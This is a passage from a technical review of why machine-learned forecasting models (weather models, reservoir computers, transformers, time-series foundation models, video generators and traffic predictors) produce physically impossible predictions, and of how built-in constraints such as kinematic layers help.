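Tests of Pangu-Weather suggest that losing fine detail can affect the large scales. In rollouts with 24-hour steps, the model's global average temperature fell by 0.034 °C a day. After the first day, the model cooled more over the next 24 hours when it continued from its own forecast than when it started from the real weather at that time. By day 10, its forecasts were also smoother than the real weather. Pantiukhin and colleagues slightly smoothed the real weather before giving it to the model. In the evaluation tests, this alone reproduced 87 to 89% of the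 extra cooling.

They used the difference between forecasts from smoothed and unsmoothed inputs to calculate a correction to 6,144 output weights. The correction reduced the average temperature error after 60 days from −2.09 to −0.78 °C, more than random edits did. But in ten-day forecasts outside the training years, adding a fixed amount of warming at every step worked at least as well. The smoothing experiment is therefore better evidence for the cause than the correction's success, though it concerns a slow drift in temperature rather than a blow-up.

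## Regimes that never appear in the training data

A frictionless spring behaves the same way wherever it starts. Many other systems can settle into different kinds of behaviour, depending on the starting state or the value of a constant. If the training data contains only one kind, a model has to predict the others without examples.

### A mass with two resting places

Suppose a mass moves with friction along a track with two dips. In the Duffing system, its position x and velocity v follow

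dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5v.

The mass can rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. It can also balance on the hump at x = 0, but the slightest push sends it down one side. Each of the two stable resting states is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A system with more than one attractor is multistable.

The energy is E = ½v² − ½x² + x⁴/40, and friction reduces it at the rate 0.5v². E is −2.5 for a mass at rest at the bottom of either dip and 0 for a mass balanced on the hump. Once E falls below 0, the mass can never leave its dip.

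Suppose every training trajectory ends in the left dip, and the model predicts that a mass at rest near the bottom of the right dip will roll over to the left. This is physically impossible because the mass would have to gain about 2.5 units of energy with nothing pushing it. If a mass starts with enough energy to reach either dip, predicting the wrong one is inaccurate but physically possible.

### Why one basin does not determine another

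*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) analyses when a model that is correct in some basins must also be correct in the rest. It defines two errors. The statistical error uses a form of the Wasserstein distance to compare how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space, summed over all starting states. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model predicts the wrong long-run behaviour. A prediction counts as correct only if the predicted attractor lies close to the true one, its Lyapunov exponents have the correct signs, and the largest exponent is within 25% of its true value.

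Their first theorem states that if a model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. The topological error counts the starts that lead to the wrong place, which include every start in the missed basin. The two Duffing basins are mirror images, so a model that misses one of them has a topological error of at least 0.5 over a symmetric range of starts. The result is weaker for the statistical error, which the proof writes as the basin's volume times a typical mismatch that can vary from one basin or model to another. The theorem assumes that connected basins fill a bounded state space, apart from a set of zero volume, and that the attractors are far enough apart to distinguish.

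The second theorem shows that, for learners that can represent any smooth vector field, infinitely many fields match the training basins exactly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. The spring example has the same ambiguity, since adding a term that vanishes on the recorded circle leaves the fit unchanged. The theorem needs one technical condition, that the flow in the unobserved region does not carry every part of that region into every other part.

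This means that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee correct predictions, but a model could still make them, because some of the fields that fit perfectly are also correct everywhere. The theorem doesn't determine which field a given training method will find.

A learner with the right structure can do much better. SINDy, which builds an equation from a list of candidate terms, recovers the whole vector field from one trajectory if the list contains the right terms. This fails if the trajectory itself satisfies an equation made of listed terms. For example, the frictionless spring traces the circle x² + v² = 1, so one trajectory is not enough if the list includes a constant and squared terms. On the Duffing system, SINDy recovered both dips from data in one basin only when its list included x³.

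### Three kinds of network on the same test

Göring and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on four Duffing trajectories from a single basin, 50 times each. One was a neural ODE, and another was a recurrent network built from straight-line pieces. The third was a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections. Its internal state r changes with each input u according to

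new r = tanh(Wr + Vu + b),  prediction = M × (new r),

sometimes with part of the old state carried over. The numbers in W, V and b stay as they were drawn. Training sets only the output weights M, by linear regression, which takes seconds or less.

All three kinds of network followed the training trajectories but failed to reproduce the other resting state. They also failed on a system with two separate chaotic attractors, where the neural ODEs' forecasts diverged from many starting states. Networks of the same design learned both attractors in each system when the training data covered both basins, so the networks were large enough for the task. Adding trajectories from the original basin did not help the piecewise-linear network.

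In a further experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 piecewise-linear networks that had learned both Duffing basins and retrained them on data from only one. The error rose about twentyfold in the other basin and hardly changed in the one used for retraining. They found that solutions covering both basins occupy narrower regions of low loss, which gradient descent tends to leave. Networks with standard starting weights also begin with a single resting state. Neither finding explains the reservoir computer's failure, because linear regression solves for its weights directly.

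### A reservoir computer that found the missing dip

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got the opposite result using reservoir computers on the same Duffing system with the same constants. They trained a network of only 75 units on ten trajectories that all ended in the left dip. Given ten observations of a new trajectory, the network usually predicted the correct dip, even when it was the right one, where no training trajectory had ended. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between the basins.

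The result depended on where the training trajectories began. When their starting positions and velocities were between −10 and 10, the network did about as well as one trained on both basins. When they were between −4 and 4, it missed the right dip and predicted that the mass would settle near x = 1.11. That is physically impossible because the track still pushes the mass at that point with a force of about 0.97.

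The equations suggest that the range matters because a wide one includes paths around the region missing from the training data. No training trajectory can enter the part of the right dip where E is below 0, since a mass there stays on the right. But a fast mass can cross the right dip, turn round beyond it and come back to settle on the left, so its path in the plane of position and velocity goes around the missing region. Integrating the equations shows that no such path exists for starts between −4 and 4, but some do for starts between −6 and 6, and the network still found the right dip with that wider range. The successful networks therefore filled a gap that their data surrounded, which is easier than predicting a distant region.

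The two studies also differed in method. Göring and colleagues started their reservoir computer from a single observation and did not penalise large output weights. Norton and colleagues used a small penalty and added slight noise to the training data. They suggest that linear regression favours solutions with small weights, and that these simple solutions often extrapolate well, but they did not test this.

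Their second system was a pendulum with friction hanging over three magnets, whose basins of attraction are finely interwoven. A reservoir computer trained on 100 trajectories ending at one magnet predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the last observation. Only 9 of 90,000 forecasts ended at an attractor that doesn't exist. Near one of the unseen magnets, however, the sample forecasts ended in a small loop that never died away, which is impossible for a pendulum with friction and no driving force.

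### Past a tipping point

A system can also enter a new regime when one of its constants changes. With a steady force F added, the Duffing mass follows dv/dt = x − 0.1x³ − 0.5v + F. Suppose the mass starts at rest in the left dip. As F slowly increases, that dip becomes shallower until it disappears at F = 1.22, and the mass rolls to the right. Such an abrupt change is a tipping point. Reducing F to 1 does not bring the mass back, because the right dip is still there. A change that does not reverse at the same value is hysteretic.

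In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (2022), Patel and Ott trained reservoir computers on systems drifting towards a tipping point. The networks received a signal that rose steadily with time, but not the value of the changing parameter. In one test, the parameter ρ of the Lorenz system increased until regular cycles gave way to chaos, near ρ = 166. The training data contained only the cycles, but the forecasts still became chaotic by t = 80, compared with t = 60 for the true system, and their values had nearly the right distribution.

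That success required a large enough drift. In the first test, ρ rose by several units during training, to 162. When it rose by less than 0.1, the forecasts kept cycling after the true system had become chaotic. Adding small random disturbances to the system itself fixed this, because they pushed the state off its cycle and the training data then included examples of how nearby states move.

The choice of network settings also mattered. When Patel and Ott chose the settings by short-term accuracy alone, the forecasts in the first Lorenz test never became chaotic, so they also scored each set of candidate settings on how realistic its long rollouts were.

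For the Ikeda map, a two-variable model of light in an optical cavity, the network needed disturbances strong enough to cause occasional large excursions during training, which gave it a few examples from the larger region that the system would later occupy. Even so, some forecasts (fewer than 5%) diverged to very large values after the tipping point, and Patel and Ott excluded them from their statistics.

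The method failed on a hysteretic tipping point in the Lorenz system, where a steady state becomes unstable and the system jumps to a distant chaotic attractor. Without disturbances, the forecast stayed at the old steady state. With disturbances, it correctly left that state but then grew without bound. Combining the network with Lorenz equations in which two constants were twice their true values kept the forecasts bounded and realistic, though the timing was still off. Neither the network nor the faulty equations could do this alone. The forecasts had diverged because the network lacked information about the distant region, and even rough physical knowledge supplied enough to prevent this.

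### A food chain that collapses

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compares transformers with reservoir computers on a model food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator. In this model, K is the amount of the resource that the environment could support without consumers. The three populations fluctuate chaotically forever when K is below 0.99976, but above that value they fluctuate only for a while before the predators die out.

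Both kinds of network received K as an input and trained on data for K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They forecast well at those values over several cycles. At K = 1.0, the reservoir computer predicted fluctuations followed by collapse, as in the true system, but the transformer predicted that the populations would keep fluctuating.

Zhai and colleagues also tested a model of voltage collapse in a power system, the Ikeda map, and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, whose chaotic waves give way to a regular travelling wave. For each of the first three systems, they trained each kind of network 50 times and made 20 forecasts per network from different starting data. They raised the constant step by step until the network predicted a collapse or they reached the end of the search range. The table shows how often the networks predicted a collapse and the average value of the constant at which they did.

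| System | True critical value | Transformer | Reservoir computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 38%, at 1.150 | 100%, at 0.99986 |
| Power system | 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.026 | 100%, at 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 0% | 100%, at 1.0073 |
| Chaotic waves | 200.04 | 30%, at 200.33 | 94%, at 200.16 |

The paper states that transformers never predicted a collapse, but that can only be true of tests just past the critical value. On the food chain, they did predict one in 38% of runs, though on average only after K had exceeded the last training value by eight times the width of the training range. For the chaotic waves, the transformer's average was much closer to the truth. Training on 21 to 31 values of the constant instead of three did not make the transformers predict collapse in the first three systems. Changing their size between about 0.7 and 15 million parameters did not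 help either.

Two pretrained forecasting models, used without further training, also failed. PANDA, trained on more than 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, predicted several cycles of the food chain accurately but could not sustain realistic fluctuations in long forecasts. Chronos-2, a general time-series model, did worse. Neither could reproduce the chaotic regime itself over long periods, so their failures reveal little about collapse in particular.

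The transformer's forecast at K = 1.0 shows no obvious fault. The populations stay in the range they had at K = 0.99, and any short stretch of the forecast could be real because the true system also fluctuates for a time before it collapses. But the fluctuations cannot continue forever at K = 1.0, although the same forecast would be realistic at K = 0.99. Only a long rollout, combined with knowledge of the critical value, can reveal the error.

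### What supplies the missing information

The successes do not contradict the theorem of Göring and colleagues. One can treat K as an extra state variable that never changes, which makes K = 1.0 a part of the state space that the training data never visit. A model could then include the term

c(K − 0.97)(K − 0.98)(K − 0.99),

which is zero at all three training values whatever c is. The data cannot exclude it. But at K = 1.0 the product of the brackets is only 0.000006, so c would have to exceed 160,000 to change a rate by 1. A method that favours small weights will tend to avoid such a term, and the rates it learns will then vary smoothly with K. In the food chain they really do, even though the long-run behaviour changes abruptly.

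A parameter input is not enough to predict an unseen regime, because the transformers had one too and failed. Zhai and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for why reservoir computers did better, based on architecture. A reservoir computer has an internal state that evolves from step to step, while a transformer computes each value from a window of up to 512 past values. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a transformer's window also changes at each step of a rollout and determines the next value, so it acts as a state.

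Their comparison leaves other explanations open. The reservoir computers were already more accurate at the training values, with an error of 0.002 on the food chain against 0.026 for the transformers. This matters because going from K = 0.99 to K = 1.0 changes only one term in the equations, by 1%. Zhai and colleagues also tuned the reservoir computer separately for each system, including how strongly the constant affected it, but used the same transformer settings for the first three systems. They trained the transformers with noise of 0.05. If this noise also reached the parameter input, it would have hidden the steps of 0.01 in K and the much smaller steps of 0.00005 in the power system's constant. An LSTM trained by gradient descent with the same inputs would help separate the effect of a recurrent state from the effect of the training method.

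Reservoir computing is not sufficient either. It failed in the tests by Göring and colleagues, in the narrow-range tests by Norton and colleagues, and at the hysteretic tipping point. It worked when the training data surrounded the missing region, or when drift, disturbances or several values of a constant showed how the motion was changing. All of these networks were purely data-driven, so a model does not always need built-in physics to predict a new regime. Without it, though, the forecast depends on whether the new regime continues a trend already in the data.

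## Matching patterns without learning the law

A model can make physically impossible forecasts even when its training data contain enough information to identify the system's law. Many other rules predict the next step almost perfectly, and the model may learn one of them instead. Its forecasts then fail over longer periods. In the ambiguity discussed earlier, several rules fit the data equally well, whereas here the true law fits better than the others, though sometimes only slightly.

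Take the frictionless spring, recorded every 0.01 time units. The rule that the mass stays where it is explains 99.99% of the variation in its next position. A better rule, that the mass keeps its current velocity, predicts

next position = 2 × (latest position) − (position before that)

and explains 99.999999%. The exact law has the same form, with 1.9999 in place of 2. In a rollout, however, the first rule freezes the mass in the middle of a swing, and the second sends it away in a straight line. Measurement errors of only 0.001 would add at least 200 times as much to the training loss as the second rule's mistakes do, so replacing that rule with the exact law would barely lower the loss.

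### Copying from the record

Pretrained time-series models, or foundation models, such as TimesFM and Chronos, forecast a new series from a recorded stretch of it, called the context. In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) studied how these models forecast chaotic systems and found that Chronos often finds an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest one and repeats what came next.

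Zhang and Gilpin wrote a short program that forecasts only by matching patterns. It takes the last few values, finds the closest match earlier in the context, and copies everything from there to the end of the context. It repeats the copy until the forecast is long enough.

They tested the program on 135 simulated chaotic systems, using 512 values of one variable to predict the next 300. Those 300 values cover ten Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The program had a lower average error than six foundation models, and its forecasts also matched the attractors better. In a test with slight noise, its forecasts stayed accurate for 2.17 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos and between 0.79 and 1.07 for three other models.

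A copied forecast contains only recorded values, so it can't diverge or cross a limit that those values stay within. But it can violate other physical constraints. Suppose the swings of an unpushed pendulum shrink by 10% per cycle. The closest match is normally one cycle earlier, so the program repeats the last recorded cycle forever. At each restart, the swing jumps back to its size one cycle before, so the pendulum's energy rises by about 23% even though nothing has pushed it.

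Copying also requires a close match in the context. Zhang and Gilpin show that the program's error one step ahead falls roughly as L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context and d is the fractal dimension of the attractor, a measure of how many directions it fills. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much context, which is about four times as much for the Lorenz attractor, whose dimension is just above 2, and about a thousand times for an attractor of dimension 10.

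The study shows that copying is enough to beat these models on this test, but it doesn't show that all of them copy. Even Chronos must sometimes do something else, because it beat the program when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it does well with short contexts by continuing the local trend.

### Why squared error leads to impossible averages

Several of the other models instead predicted swings that were too small, and their forecasts often moved quickly towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this behaviour in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error.

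As the spring showed earlier, the average of all possible futures gets the lowest squared error even when it is not itself possible. The mass on a track with two dips is another example. Suppose the available data leave a 70% chance that the mass will come to rest in the right dip, at x = 3.16, and a 30% chance that it will end in the left one, at x = −3.16. A forecast f then has an expected squared error of

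0.7(3.16 − f)² + 0.3(−3.16 − f)².

This error is lowest, at 8.4, when the prediction is the average of the two outcomes, f = 1.26. Predicting the right dip, the more likely outcome, gives an error of 12. But the mass cannot rest at 1.26, because the track there still pushes it towards the right dip.

Chronos uses a different loss, cross-entropy. It divides the possible values into ranges and predicts a probability for each. Such a model can assign 70% to one dip and 30% to the other, and a forecast sampled from those probabilities will end in one of the two dips.

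However, squared error may not fully explain the muted forecasts. Chronos-Bolt also predicts probabilities, and its forecasts drifted towards the average too. Zhang and Gilpin used the median of its predictions at each time, which can hide swings whose timing is uncertain.

Their test on a turbulent wake behind a cylinder shows that squared error can be misleading. After 50 steps, Time-MoE had a lower squared error (0.278) than DynaMix (0.490), a recurrent model pretrained on simulated dynamical systems. Yet DynaMix reproduced the distribution of states much better, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.005 compared with 0.070. The errors varied widely between forecasts.

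### Training on long-run behaviour

These models differ in much more than their losses. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, changed only the loss, using a model with just two parameters. In its simplest form, the model has one parameter, α, and the rule

next state = c′ + α(z − c),

where z is the current state, c is the nearest state in the context, and c′ is the state recorded just after c. With α = 0, the model jumps to c′ and from then on copies the context. With α = 1, it adds the recorded change to its own state and so keeps its distance from the recorded path. With α above 1, that distance grows until another recorded state becomes the nearest.

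They fitted the two-parameter model to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimising the squared error one step ahead generally gave α below 1, so the forecasts settled into repeating cycles. Minimising the difference between the long-run distributions of true and predicted states gave a median α of about 1.01, and most forecasts were chaotic. The true and predicted Lyapunov exponents correlated at 0.18 with the one-step loss and 0.90 with the long-run loss, although neither loss included the exponents.

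This is good evidence that training with a one-step loss can lead to the wrong kind of motion even when the same model can produce the right kind. It may overstate the effect in larger networks, because chaotic systems stretch differences in some directions and shrink them in others, while this model uses a single α for all directions. The one-step version was also more accurate at moderate forecast lengths. The long-run loss has another drawback, since the model's forecasts are certain to stay bounded when α is below 1 but not when it is above 1.

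Hemmer and colleagues prove that a copied forecast always ends in a cycle and so can never be truly chaotic. Zhang and Gilpin accept that the forecast is periodic, but point out that a long enough copied stretch has nearly the right statistics, including the rate at which nearby paths separate. A long copy can therefore look chaotic over any finite test.

A larger model can be trained with both kinds of loss. In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems. Its loss includes the squared error and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of trajectories. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the predicted set plus the average similarity within the true set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If a model always predicted 1.26 for the mass on the track, this term would penalise it because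 none of the true outcomes is near 1.26.

On 9,300 unfamiliar systems, ChaosNexus was about as accurate point by point as PANDA, which trained on the same collection, and it reproduced the attractors better. The models also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. General-purpose models did worse despite training on more data. Chronos improved after further training on the chaotic systems, which suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

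Matching the distribution of states isn't enough. A forecast that ran the spring's circle backwards would visit the same states as often as the real spring does, but the mass would move left whenever its predicted velocity pointed right. A loss on long-run statistics therefore needs a second term that penalizes states in the wrong order, as the squared error does in ChaosNexus.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

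In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts motion well has learned the law behind it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

The spring example showed that a model can reach such a score without a good rule. But compared with assuming that a planet stays where it is, this transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and still about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

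The researchers then trained the transformer further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a few examples should be enough if it had already learned Newton's law. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

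Missing information about mass does not explain all the failures. One objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a model that sees only positions can't work out the full force. But in the solar-system test, the researchers removed the masses by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also repeated the larger test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal the masses, and again got a wrong formula.

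The transformer may still have had useful information about gravity that the extra training failed to bring out. Its accurate forecasts also show that a model can predict orbits for at least 100 steps without passing this test. The study is therefore evidence that good prediction doesn't require Newton's law, but not that lacking the law causes impossible forecasts.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons for this result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and given each range its own list of initially random numbers. The network had to learn which ranges were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers directly on the coordinates of simpler orbits, using squared error.

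When the first version of the model predicted the next 50 positions from the previous 50, its predictions often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this. Since the noise carries no information about gravity, the improvement suggests that errors growing during the rollout caused the failures, rather than the model's not having learned the law of gravity.

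They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. To see what it had learned, they tested how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce a physical quantity, scoring a perfect match as 1.

| Past positions used | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network computes something very close to Newton's force. With 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and then continue the curve.

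The version given more past positions made better long forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise. Computing a velocity from two positions magnifies the errors in them, as in the double-pendulum example, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the error.

So a model can forecast well while encoding a different description of the motion from the one researchers look for. An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun, but it would fail if a second planet pulled strongly on the first. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based version to handle unfamiliar situations better, though they did not test this. Their method shows that the information is present in the network, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it to forecast.

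### Imitating the nearest case

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports physically impossible predictions from diffusion models trained on up to 3 million simulated videos of moving balls. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest.

In the simplest task, a ball rolls at constant speed. For speeds within the training range, the largest model trained on the most data had an average velocity error of 0.012. This is almost perfect, since measuring velocity from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. For speeds or sizes outside the training range, the error was 0.427.

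The models' failures suggest that they were imitating similar training videos. After training on speeds from 2.5 to 4, a model given a slower ball made it speed up. If a ball goes from a speed of 1 to 2.5 with nothing pushing it, its kinetic energy rises more than sixfold. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls turned round after the first frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the closest match was then a ball moving fast in the opposite direction, because its position can be similar even though its velocity is different.

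In another test, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When given red squares and blue balls, the model turned the squares into balls and the balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases. No object had changed shape in the training videos, so the data fitted both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are balls.

These tests also involve missing data, because the models had seen no slow balls or red squares, but they provide evidence of how a model fills that gap. The simple rule of constant velocity would have covered both the training videos and the new speeds, but the models did not learn it. When Kang and colleagues left out only a narrow range of speeds, the models filled it in correctly. For collisions, the models also did well on unfamiliar combinations of speeds surrounded by familiar ones.

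The videos were no longer than those used in training, so these failures don't depend on passing the training horizon. But in a longer forecast, the same pattern matching could make predictions worse as soon as an error produced a speed the model hadn't seen in training.

### Scale and newer models

More data and larger networks did not make predictions accurate at speeds outside the training range. A medium-sized network's velocity error at those speeds was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better than one with 310 million.

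Variety helped much more when the test scenes combined familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object and asked people to judge whether the generated videos broke physical laws. The share of videos of new combinations that did so fell from 67% when the models were trained on 6 combinations to 10% when they were trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, but models trained on the smaller set already did well on new videos of familiar combinations, so the range of combinations was probably the main reason for the improvement.

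Generated videos look much better since then, but *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still concludes that video models capture regularities associated with physics without enforcing physical laws. For time series, *Noise Titration* (2026) reports that many foundation models' forecasts of chaotic systems drifted until they were uninformative. Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, generally performed best. The models did even worse when the system's constants changed gradually or its behaviour switched. They did much better on non-chaotic series, where the recent past is a good guide to the near future.

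Pretraining on dynamical systems produces more realistic long forecasts, but this does not show that the models have learned physical laws. Hemmer and colleagues simplified DynaMix step by step into their two-parameter model, which performed about as well as the original or better. With α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, the simplified model still performed about as well as models trained separately on each test system. Its only information about each system was the context, and it forecast only by following the nearest recorded path while letting small differences grow.

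## Missing links between predicted quantities, and what imposing them achieves

Physical quantities depend on one another. A car's speed is the rate of change of its position, and the temperature of a layer of air determines its thickness. A purely data-driven model usually predicts such quantities as separate outputs, and its training loss measures the error in each one separately. The outputs can then each be nearly right but physically impossible in combination. If the missing link causes this impossibility, building the link into the model should prevent it.

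### Small errors that produce impossible motion

As the earlier traffic example showed, a model's position errors of only 5 centimetres, at steps of 0.1 seconds, can make a computed acceleration impossible. They also distort the speed. If one position is 5 centimetres too far back and the next is 5 centimetres too far forward, the computed speed is 1 m/s too high. Acceleration is more sensitive because it depends on three positions:

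acceleration = (next position − 2 × present position + last position) / 0.1².

With errors of +5, −5 and +5 centimetres, the computed acceleration is wrong by 20 m/s², about two and a half times what tyre grip allows. Yet these errors add only 0.0025 m² to the mean squared error.

Adding speed as another output doesn't solve the problem. The model might predict a speed of 10 m/s for a car whose predicted positions imply 11 m/s, and the loss doesn't penalise the mismatch. If the model instead predicts acceleration and calculates speed and position from it, the two always agree, but they can still be wrong. An acceleration that is 1 m/s² too high throughout puts the car 18 metres too far ahead after 6 seconds, although a real car could easily move like that.

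### Populations below zero

In the Lotka-Volterra model, the missing link is the condition described earlier, that a population's rate of change is zero when the population is zero. Without prey, for example, the predators follow dy/dt = −3y. Suppose a network instead learns

dy/dt = −3y − 0.1.

At y = 1, the error is about 3% of the true rate. At y = 0, the true rate is zero but the learned population still falls. Starting from 1, it becomes negative after about 1.15 time units and settles near −0.03.

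A slightly negative value can have large effects later. Even in the exact Lotka-Volterra equations, a negative number of predators makes the prey grow faster than they would with no predators. Once there are more than 3 prey, the prey increase and the predators decrease without limit.

One remedy is to predict the logarithms v = ln x and u = ln y. The populations are then e^v and e^u, which are positive whatever the network predicts. The exact equations become

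dv/dt = 1.5 − e^u,  du/dt = e^v − 3.

But this doesn't stop runaway growth. If the network adds a false term 0.01(u − ln 1.5) to the second equation, the invariant H changes at the rate

0.01(e^u − 1.5)(u − ln 1.5).

The two brackets always have the same sign, so H never falls. The cycles keep widening and their peaks grow without limit, although neither population ever becomes negative.

### Impossible steps in predicted traffic

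*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a traffic model predicts physically impossible motion. The model, a transformer called HPTR, receives the first five seconds of a driving scene and predicts the next six. The scenes come from Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 real driving scenes with measurements every 0.1 seconds. A predicted step counts as infeasible if the acceleration exceeds 8 m/s² or the path turns with a radius below about 3.3 metres.

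| Violation | Recorded data | HPTR forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with too much acceleration | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Steps with too sharp a turn | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| Trajectories with too much acceleration | 11.9% | 60.5% |
| Trajectories with too sharp a turn | 25.2% | 37.2% |
| Trajectories with either | 28.9% | 89.1% |

A trajectory is infeasible if even one of its 60 steps is, so the share of infeasible trajectories is much higher than the share of infeasible steps. *TPK*, a companion study, found nearly the same totals, 27.0% for the data and 88.0% for HPTR. It also found recorded car accelerations of up to 202 m/s², which must be measurement errors.

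Both studies suggest that HPTR copies such noise from its training data. Copying could explain most of the sharp turns, which are only slightly more common in the forecasts than in the recordings. It explains the excessive accelerations less well, because HPTR exceeded the acceleration limit in about six times as many steps as the data did. Small, unrelated errors in successive positions would produce these extra accelerations.

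The forecasts cover the same six seconds as the training loss, so these violations occur within the training horizon and cannot result from running the model beyond it.

### Building a car's motion into the network

A kinematic layer is a set of equations at the end of a network that turns driving commands into positions. Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, introduced one for cars. For each step of 0.1 seconds, it works as follows:

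1. The network outputs an acceleration a and a steering angle γ instead of a position.
2. The layer limits the acceleration to between −8 and 8 m/s² and the steering angle to between −45° and 45°.
3. It calculates the next position, heading and speed from the current ones.
4. The result becomes the starting point for the next step.

The third step uses the equations

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β),  dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β),
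dψ/dt = (v/l) sin β,  dv/dt = a.

Here v is the speed, ψ is the heading and l is the distance from the car's centre to its rear axle. The angle β between the heading and the direction of motion is given by tan β = (l/w) tan γ, where γ is the steering angle and w is the distance between the axles. For a car with w = 2.8 metres and its centre midway between the axles, the tightest possible turn has a radius of about 3.1 metres. The speed can change by at most 0.8 m/s per step.

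Training still compares only positions. The optimiser can trace a position error back through these equations to the acceleration and steering angle that caused it, so the data do not have to include recorded driving commands.

Cui and colleagues tested the layer on 240 hours of driving in US cities. The table shows average errors six seconds ahead and the share of trajectories that turn too sharply.

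| Method | Position error (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the current motion, no learning | 10.58 | 18.88 | 0% |
| Network predicting positions | 4.25 | 7.69 | 26.0% |
| Network predicting positions and headings | 4.32 | 7.09 | 20.7% |
| Network with constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 | 8.68 | 0% |
| Network with kinematic layer | 4.21 | 4.92 | 0% |

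The network that predicted headings separately still made many infeasible forecasts, because nothing tied the headings to the positions. Adding the kinematic layer eliminated the infeasible turns without reducing position accuracy. Continuing the current motion (first row) never broke the limit, but its position error was two and a half times as large, so feasibility alone does not guarantee accuracy.

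Most infeasible forecasts from the position-only networks involved slow or stopping cars. If a car moves forward 5 centimetres in a step, a sideways error of 5 centimetres turns its apparent direction by 45°.

On Argoverse 2, enforcing feasibility did reduce accuracy somewhat. HPTR makes several forecasts for each car, and one common score is the average position error of the best of six. That error was 0.88 metres for HPTR and 1.10 metres with a plain kinematic layer. Part of the increase arises because some of the recorded motions are impossible. Even a simulated car that follows the recordings as closely as the limits allow has an error of 0.21 metres. In the earlier test by Cui and colleagues, the tracking software had already smoothed the recordings using the same equations of motion, which may be why the layer didn't reduce accuracy there.

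Abouelazm and colleagues reduced the error by also linking the car to the road. Their network computes a path between the left and right edges of the road, as a weighted average of the two. The final layer then steers the car towards a point on that path 10 metres ahead. If the point lies s metres to one side of the car's current direction, the car must turn with a curvature of 2s/10². A point 1 metre to the side therefore requires a turn with a radius of 50 metres. The best-of-six error with this method was 0.95 metres, and all trajectories were feasible.

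The road link also helped in unfamiliar scenes. When the researchers bent the roads in 100 scenes, 66% of HPTR's trajectories left the road at some point, compared with 1% for the new method. On left U-turns, which did not occur in the training data, HPTR's best-of-six error was 7.42 metres. The plain kinematic layer made these forecasts physically possible but increased the error to 10.29 metres. With the road link, the error was 3.11 metres.

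A constraint must also suit the object. In *TPK*, equations that prevent sideways movement could reproduce the recorded pedestrians' paths only with an average error of 0.52 metres, while equations that allow acceleration in any direction reproduced them to within 0.0002 metres.

### Temperature and thickness in a weather model

In the atmosphere, the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. This hydrostatic balance fixes the thickness of the layer between two pressure levels:

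thickness = (R·T/g) ln(p₂/p₁),

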